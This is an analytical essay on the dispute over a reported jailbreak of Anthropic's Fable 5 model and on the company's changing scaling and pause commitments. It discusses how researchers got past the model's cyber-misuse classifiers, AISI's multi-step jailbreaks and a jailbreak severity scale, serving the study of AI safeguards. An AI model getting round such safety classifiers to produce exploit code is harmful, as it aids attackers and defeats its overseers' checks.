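On 30 June Anthropic published test results to support this claim. It said that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested those three models on that task, along with Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, so its success is good evidence that the task was easy.

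However, Anthropic's statement of 12 June had not mentioned the exploit code and had described the technique only as a way to identify flaws. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the ability to write such a "proof of concept" seemed to have alarmed the White House. Anthropic's first public reassurance had therefore omitted the detail that probably worried officials most. This made the reassurance look less candid than it needed to, since the company turned out to have a good answer.

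### The safety margin

Anthropic says Fable 5 refused the first request and accepted the second because it designed the model's classifiers to block more than they need to. They are meant to stop clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that could help either an attacker or a defender. They also block a *safety margin* of requests that are probably harmless, in order to catch harmful requests that look slightly more innocent than they are. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

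According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguard and got into the safety margin around harmful requests, but did not reach the harmful requests themselves.

The explanation is reasonable, but it accounts for the list of flaws better than for the exploit code. In a later post, Anthropic put exploit development among the "high-risk dual use" activities that Fable 5 should block, and said it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A short demonstration for a known flaw is much less useful to an attacker than a finished tool, and security teams routinely write such demonstrations. Still, an official could fairly ask why Anthropic treated this kind of code as routine defensive work in one post and put something similar on the blocked list in the next.

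The abilities of other models also help determine whether a request to find flaws belongs in the margin. Anthropic classes a search for flaws as low-risk if widely available tools could find them, and as high-risk if not. A classifier has to classify the request before anyone knows what the model will find.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company said the model might provide some information in the remaining cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the company also relies on monitoring to detect people who keep trying. The 99% figure covers only this technique, and attackers can look for others.

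The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that using Fable 5 to look for academic papers on jailbreaks triggered the safeguards, and the system switched to a weaker model. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking the particular technique, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful for some harmless work.

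### "Serious" by definition

Sacks rejected the claim that the jailbreak was minor. According to Tom's Hardware, he argued that a bypass which lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He was right if the bypass did that, but Anthropic claimed it did not, and his argument assumes that it did. A jailbreak can get past a safeguard without giving anyone a usable cyberweapon.

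Published accounts conflict about how far the researchers got. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Moussouris, who had read Amazon's paper, described no such result. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack, and that Amazon was not claiming to have made Fable 5 search for flaws in something as large as the whole core of Linux. The government has published no evidence for the Fox Business account, although the five other companies may have found things not in Amazon's paper.

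A better objection to Anthropic's reassurance is that the test used simple, known flaws. Weaker models might match Fable 5 on those and still be worse at finding flaws on their own. Mythos alarmed people in April because it could find unknown flaws in heavily checked software and combine them, an ability the test did not measure.

Suppose a strong model finds 98% of simple flaws and 40% of difficult ones, while a weak model finds 95% and 2%. In a test with five simple flaws, both would find all five about 70% of the time. They would usually look identical, even though the strong model finds 20 times as many difficult flaws, which are the ones that matter. Anthropic's comparison shows that the output in Amazon's report was harmless, but not that the same technique would produce only harmless output on harder code.

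Stamos's account answers part of this objection, since the researchers had not got Fable 5 to search autonomously. But other testers had made some progress toward that. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports, citing Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, that Britain's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model works through many steps. That is more worrying than anything in the published descriptions of Amazon's paper, because Fable 5 would differ most from weaker models on such tasks. Anthropic did not count AISI's jailbreak as universal.

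In April, AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Fable 5's safeguards may therefore have been among the best available, as Anthropic said, and still not good enough for a model this capable. A more capable model can pose a greater risk than its competitors even with better safeguards, because its misuse could do more harm.

### Moussouris and the open letter

Moussouris was well qualified to judge the paper. She had set up Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes for paying outsiders to report security flaws, and she sat on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which had just issued the controls. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote on X, as quoted by Ma (2026) in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*. She concluded that the researchers had not bypassed the guardrails, since defenders need a model to find, fix and test flaws.

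She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic had chosen her and given her the paper privately, and she said she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. She had also spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work from an international export-control agreement, so Anthropic could have guessed roughly what she would think. Her verdict is therefore weaker evidence than one from a reviewer whom both sides had picked. This doesn't make her description of the experiment unreliable, and Anthropic's later account broadly agrees with it.

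On Sunday 14 June Stamos published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. More than 40 security specialists had signed by that evening, including people from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia, and the number later passed 100. As SC Media reports, the signers argued that the bypass only enabled secure code review, and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi could do the same. They also thought the ban would hurt defenders more than attackers, because only defenders obey such rules.

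Most of the signers had not read Amazon's paper. Moussouris presented this as a strength, writing that professionals were staking their reputations on the belief that "whatever the paper says", the controls were not worth the harm to defenders. Their signatures are strong evidence of what security specialists thought about the policy, but weak evidence about the bypass, because the signers would have opposed the controls regardless of what the paper contained, and many of them wanted to use the model.

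If officials believed the letter, they had less reason to worry about Fable 5 but more reason to think that Anthropic had exaggerated in April. The signers wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". Anthropic was still saying on 30 June that Mythos 5 was better at this than any other model and than nearly all human experts.

### Did Anthropic contradict itself?

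Anthropic's April warning and June reassurance are compatible, because the warning was about a model without safeguards and the reassurance was about one finding from a model with them. But the second model was low-risk only because of its safeguards, and Amazon had just shown officials a case where they failed, so Anthropic could not settle the matter by repeating that they were strong. Its comparison with other models was a better reply because it would hold even without the classifiers, but it covered only the output Amazon had obtained. For its broader claim, that Fable 5 was about as risky as models already on the market, Anthropic still needed officials to trust the classifiers.

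Blocking a request and then calling the result harmless also seemed contradictory, because a listener could take the block as an admission that the request was dangerous. The idea of a safety margin resolves this, but on 12 June Anthropic said only that many users found the safeguards too broad. It did not explain the margin properly until 30 June.

Sacks also accused Anthropic of acting inconsistently, writing that it had always put safety first but this time had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". This charge is harder to dismiss than his first. Anthropic could have taken Fable 5 offline for a weekend while both sides ran tests, and giving up that revenue would have made its concern for safety more believable than another statement could. But officials had described their evidence only verbally, and a company that withdraws a product whenever someone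 makes an unspecified complaint gives its rivals an easy way to hurt it. Given how strongly Anthropic had warned about the underlying model, a short, voluntary pause would probably still have been the better choice, and it would have been much shorter than the pause that followed.

### How officials read the company

Officials complained mostly about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and been "overly confident". The source said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A senior official complained to Fox Business of "recklessness" and said the experience had damaged trust. According to Nolan, Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei on a call that he was making a bad decision.

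Some of those who felt let down had defended the company. "Some of us said it was time to give them a chance," an administration official told Axios. "They screwed us." Multiple sources told Fox Business the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the executive order on advanced models, which Trump signed a week before the launch. Officials who had argued for working with Anthropic would have looked foolish if that test went wrong.

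These complaints concern what the company did after Amazon's call, so they don't directly show that its old warnings made its reassurance harder to believe. Other remarks are closer to direct evidence. A technology policy expert in Washington told Fox Business that the administration will take a tough stance if a company leads the conversation on AI safety and then seems reluctant to address a safety concern. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by constantly presenting its model as a weapon, since "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

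An administration official also told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That explains why officials left GPT-5.5 alone when it could produce the same output. They were judging Fable 5 by the abilities of its underlying model, which Anthropic had done more than anyone to publicise. Anthropic wanted them to judge it by the output Amazon had obtained from it. In terms of the earlier calculation, Anthropic's warning had raised the officials' estimate of the stakes.

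Anthropic's candour at the launch also counted against it. An official told Axios that the company "knew a jailbreak could happen and chose to distribute it anyway". Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that a jailbreak could happen, because it thought no developer could prevent every one. It also said the government had explicitly approved the release. If officials treat such an admission as evidence of recklessness, other developers will have less reason to make one.

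Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, doubted that the warnings were decisive. Ma quotes him as saying that the government might have reached the same conclusion about Mythos on its own, but that Anthropic's pronouncements "have not produced a healthy working relationship with the government". He also expected companies would now be less willing to tell officials about possible vulnerabilities.

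Members of Congress aimed most of their criticism at the Commerce Department. On 18 June a group of House members wrote to Lutnick with questions about his use of export controls. In July the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, at a hearing (S&P Global, 2026). Asked about Jassy's call, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

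Kessler also confirmed the order had not gone through interagency review, which he said the law did not require. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's spread. His answer suggests the recall had become useful to the department as a deterrent, whether or not the original jailbreak was serious.

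### Other possible reasons for the order

Officials may have had reasons to act against Anthropic that had little to do with the warning or the jailbreak. The most obvious is the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation, issued in early March, required the military to stop using Claude and barred defence contractors from using it in government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

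Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the export controls, and a White House official told Axios that the two were completely unrelated. However, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mentioned the restrictions alongside his own department's decision to end its contract with Anthropic, which he called "the right move", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). His comments show that he was pleased with the restrictions, but not that he helped decide on them. Bessent, who did take part in the decision, had helped to repair relations with Anthropic in April. If the administration had wanted revenge, it could also have objected to Fable 5 before its launch, when Anthropic notified it of the plan several times.

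Personal friction is better documented. One source told Axios that Anthropic and the administration seemed to "speak in different languages", and another said a solution might require only a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". An official told Fox Business that, on the Friday of the recall, the company said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

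The choice of Moussouris also made some officials trust Anthropic less, although security professionals trusted her. Axios reports that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat", and that it did not help when Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief whom Trump had fired, praised her analysis. An independent review helps a developer only if its audience accepts the reviewer as independent. Moussouris's public comments came after the order, so they may have prolonged the dispute but did not start it.

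A third explanation is that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had obtained Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Axios reports that officials had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said this was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without being threatened with export controls. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access during the talks about the jailbreak.

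Unlike the jailbreak, worry about who had access would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations and already had its hacking abilities unblocked, so nobody needed a jailbreak to use them. Worry about access would also make export controls a natural choice. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that when Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June, he referred to the models' "diversion risks", the risk that they would reach the wrong people.

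But it does not explain the timing. The government acted the day after Jassy's call, and asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. Most likely, the call triggered the order, earlier worries about China shaped it, and poor relations left officials with little patience for a company telling them not to worry. A jailbreak or a leak is alarming only if the model is dangerous, so the warning about Mythos would have mattered to both the call and the worries about China, though nobody outside the government can say how much.

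### How the dispute ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and the two sides met every day. Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, three of its senior technical staff, were due at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder, later went through the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists. According to a US official quoted by Axios, Anthropic at first wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning the solution. CAISI and the NSA tested the changes and said they were not good enough. Anthropic made further fixes, and the agency heads approved them one by one.

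On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model.

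That day, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, lend them staff and computing power, and tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and a programme for outside researchers to submit them. Many of these promises would let officials check the company's next reassurance themselves, which is more useful to them than a stronger assurance would have been.

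The government never published its tests, so the settlement does not show who was right about the original bypass. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". According to the US official, however, CAISI and the NSA rejected the first round of changes. Both accounts could be accurate if the agencies admired the safeguards overall but wanted this gap closed. Officials may also have needed a visible fix so that they could lift the controls without admitting that they had overreacted, and Anthropic may have made one for that reason.

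### Scoring the bypass

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic then began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A shared scale would have been useful on 12 June, when one side said "minor" and the other "serious" and neither had defined its terms. The draft *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores:

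- *Capability gain* is the scale's name for uplift. If there is none, scoring stops and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or types of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, and one that is already public gets full marks.

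The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if they think the criteria understate the danger. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the examples at either end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while help with a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

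An assessor who accepts Anthropic's comparison with other models could rate Amazon's bypass quite differently from one who does not. The second column below gives one plausible set of judgements by an official who does not accept the comparison.

| Criterion | Assessor who accepts the comparison | Assessor who doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models produced the same output | Low, because the tests covered only simple flaws |
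| Breadth | Not scored | Low to moderate: several flaws, in code the researchers supplied |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Moderate: a simple request, followed by manual work |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Zero on 11 June, full marks a few days later |
| Result | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0 |

Discoverability changed so quickly because Moussouris and the press published the wording of the request. In defending the model, she made the technique available to everyone, which would be harmless only if she was right about it. Her claim that nobody could properly fix the behaviour would also count against Anthropic, because the draft lists the lack of any near-term fix as a reason to raise a rating.

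Nearly everything therefore depends on capability gain, which the developer is usually the first to measure. Resilient Cyber, which supports having a scale, warns that if AI companies own the one used to rate their models, people will doubt its ratings as they doubt a software maker's scores for its own bugs. It also notes that severity depends on where a model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot, and none of the four criteria accounts for this.

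CNAS proposed a different set of four criteria: how universal a jailbreak is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, how many people can get hold of it, and its *depth*, meaning whether it works only for a single exchange or also for long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Depth addresses the objection about autonomous search. Amazon's bypass would score low on it because it involves manual steps, while AISI's jailbreak would score higher. CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models before deciding how to respond. The government's own testers would then give officials the comparison that Anthropic published on 30 June, in time to inform that decision.

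## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic and the government had never agreed on what "minor" meant when Anthropic called the Fable 5 flaw minor. The company had tried to settle such questions in advance for some other dangers. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, it listed the model abilities that would require stronger safeguards and promised to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos, but still delayed its next model in November.

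### Thresholds fixed in advance

The policy consisted of what Anthropic (2026) calls if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards. Each set was called an AI Safety Level (ASL) and numbered. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help attackers with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

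Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build a model but not yet protect it.

The promise had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

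A published threshold can make a later reassurance more informative. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a biased speaker can use a word like "minor" to cover most of the scale, but a company that has published its definition can't do so unnoticed. According to Williams and Freund, one threshold was the ability to do everything a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic does. When the company said a model fell short of this, people who used the model for research could disagree on specific grounds. The promise to pause also limited Anthropic's options.

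But the promise gave Anthropic a reason to find that its models were below the threshold, because crossing one could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund list this perverse incentive among the justifications for changing the policy. A statement that a model had crossed a threshold was easy to believe because it went against Anthropic's interest, but a finding that a model was still below one suited the company, which also ran the tests.

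In October 2024, Anthropic admitted some lapses in its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area had not designed its tests to establish the safety buffer the policy required. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders would probably not have found them, so the admission is to Anthropic's credit, but it also shows how much a finding of "below the threshold" depended on work that few other people saw.

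### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

From October 2024 the policy required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show this for biological weapons, so it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never activated before. It said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but did not claim that the model had.

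The evidence was mixed. Opus 4's system card described a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet, though someone with a good plan would still be far from having a weapon. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these tests did not show the risk was high either. It had also supported a long study in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such studies finish.

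In its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic described four layers of protection against misuse. It would vet users who needed looser rules, check requests and answers in real time with classifiers, use slower systems to search conversations for misuse afterwards, and patch new jailbreaks quickly. It also planned to make the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, harder to steal, for example by requiring more than one person to approve access.

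Anthropic has said the costs were "reasonable" without publishing a total. In a January 2025 paper, its researchers reported that an early version of the classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24% and made it refuse about 0.4% more of users' ordinary requests. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Dario Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the filters are and that rivals sometimes use the filters as a selling point against Anthropic.

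The decision is good evidence that the policy constrained Anthropic, because an opportunistic company could have called the evidence inconclusive and launched the model as usual. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent two months later.

Eight days before the launch, though, Anthropic made the standard easier to meet. The revised ASL-3 security rules no longer required protecting a model against any sophisticated insiders. The earlier rules had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that large-scale biological misuse was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from a stolen model, and that few employees would be capable of the theft. The argument is sensible, but a threshold "fixed in advance" is worth less if the company can change its requirements a week before the launch.

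### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the most demanding safeguards into the second group.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or delay release, unless rivals were going ahead unprotected | No general promise to pause |
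| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, kept whatever rivals do |
| Theft of models by governments | Protection promised at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at the level of an entry-level researcher | One threshold: AI that could fit two years of progress into one |
| Hacking | Under assessment, with no formal threshold | References removed |
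| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals |

The company's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and denied that this was a U-turn.

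Anthropic gave other reasons. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, the tests had produced uncertainty, and the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said that one company might not be able to achieve some of the future safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

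The new roadmap's goals include keeping central records of all important AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Anthropic promises to grade itself publicly on these goals, but says they are not hard commitments.

Two of the changes matter a great deal for later reassurances. On 10 February, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold of replacing an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. A critic could say that Anthropic removed the threshold just as its models were about to cross it. In Anthropic's defence, its employee Drake Thomas said that staff had been able to read drafts of a very similar policy for at least three months. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage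 by Opus 4.6, which met some of the requirements that crossing the threshold would have triggered.

The other change removed hacking from the policy. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic did this because it no longer expected hacking to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers. Six weeks later, the company announced that Mythos's hacking ability made it too dangerous for general sale. So when Anthropic said in June that Fable 5 carried little risk, officials had no published threshold for hacking to hold it to, even though it had warned them about that danger.

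### When a pause could still follow

Anthropic retained a promise to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own risks. Anthropic must then delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

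If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals' unreleased models and private safety work, and Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often not know enough. In the first situation, doubt makes going ahead easier to justify, since a company can nearly always suspect that a competitor is close behind. An outsider could seldom show that the conditions for a delay held and that Anthropic had ignored them.

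In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company can do that, so the addition gives officials nothing more to rely on.

### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to like it more as they studied it. They had never thought a pause likely, and the exception had already made the promise conditional. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Using the exception, in their view, would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred the last option because it was honest, and thought the risk reports and roadmap partly made up for losing the promise.

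Williams and Freund still worried that publishing a report that acknowledged high risk but justified a release would not show the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, as a pause would have. They also worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggested modest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum level of safety staffing or a board vote before the release of very capable models.

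Mowshowitz agreed that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the policy later, but he held that Anthropic had broken a promise others had relied on. He quoted Evan Hubinger, who had earlier told a critic of the policy that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that it was hard to take him or her seriously. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

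The policy had always said that Anthropic could revise it, so the company did not violate its text. But Thomas conceded that the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and he called this poor judgement. His admission is stronger evidence than the critics' complaints because he works for the company and approved of the new policy. Anthropic had benefited from the impression of firmer commitments when it recruited safety researchers and answered critics, and according to Williams and Freund, the company failed to correct that impression.

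Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, took the anger as a further reason to avoid hard commitments. Mowshowitz replied that such anger is how commitments are enforced. This is a dispute about audience costs, and both men have a point. The prospect of anger makes a promise believable, but a company that has faced that anger may decide to promise less. Mowshowitz concluded that readers should treat the new policy as a statement of intent and ask only whether they trust Anthropic's leaders. He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever made a long, costly pause.

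Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, approved of the emphasis on open reporting. But he told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

### A threshold met in expectation

Anthropic kept revising the thresholds. Version 3.1 clarified that the one for AI research meant a doubling in the pace of overall progress in AI capabilities, because some readers had taken it to mean a doubling in researchers' productivity. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger Anthropic had in mind. Such changes may well be improvements, but an official comparing a reassurance from March with one from June first has to check whether the words still mean the same thing.

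On 10 November, shortly before its stock-market listing, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI research. By then the threshold applied if the company either observed the speed-up or expected it. Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed from current models. METR had estimated five days before the filing that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

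The filing warned about future models and implicitly reassured readers about present ones, much like Hubinger's statement in September. Acting on an expectation was cautious, as it had been with Opus 4, because safeguards take time to build. It also let Anthropic accept the label without conceding that any existing model was that powerful.

The law punishes companies for misleading investors, so a claim in a securities filing deserves more weight than one in a blog post. However, companies list many possible dangers in these filings because doing so protects them from lawsuits. Investors may also regard AI that speeds up AI research as excellent news, so a statement that admitted a danger to regulators could also promote the company to shareholders.

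The finding also required much less of Anthropic than it would have before February. Under the old policy, it would have meant much stronger safeguards, or a pause until they were ready. Under version 3.0, it meant security research, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, tests of the model's behaviour, and outside review of the resulting risk reports. The lower stakes made it easier for Anthropic to be frank, as those on Karnofsky's side of the argument would predict, but they also made the finding weaker evidence of the company's candour.

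### The November delay

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued.

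Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its protections against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into making later models more capable. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

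Anthropic could build a stronger model but judged its protections inadequate and waited, which is close to what its 2023 policy would have required. In February Kaplan had said that stopping would help nobody. Nine months later the company accepted a delay that no rival had agreed to match and that, as far as outsiders can tell, no rule required. But it had not published the standard that the next model must meet, so outsiders will find it hard to judge in January whether Anthropic has met it or has just decided to stop waiting.

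### How much did the delay cost?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it, and the company could not get the time back. Pausing releases and moving researchers away from building models also cost Anthropic revenue for as long as the pause lasts.

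The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In the group's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the announcement a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

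That estimate measures the benefit to the world, which can be tiny even when the sacrifice is large. Anthropic may still have sacrificed a lot if the delay achieves little because rivals carry on, but it sacrificed little if the reason is that its own research hardly slows down. The announcement somewhat supports the second explanation, since smaller experiments continued and existing models could still help with them.

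The 14-day wait may do more than the training delay, because it applies to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the AI Futures Project's model, that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the low end of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants lawmakers to consider, would delay it by 126 days. Research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. The mathematician Häggström, who had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 85 km/h.

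The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests that Anthropic will give up less alone than it would if everyone had to, which is consistent with its argument about collective action. But in Quek's experiments, small sacrifices often did not make a speaker more credible, and a two-week wait that the company calls an experiment looks like a small sacrifice.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not behave as though the company had made a great sacrifice. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in codebreaking, but even an insincere company might pause if doing so raised its value. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for the next stage of work anyway. Another replied that if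 the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would expose it. Such exposure is somewhat more likely now that outside evaluators are working inside Anthropic.

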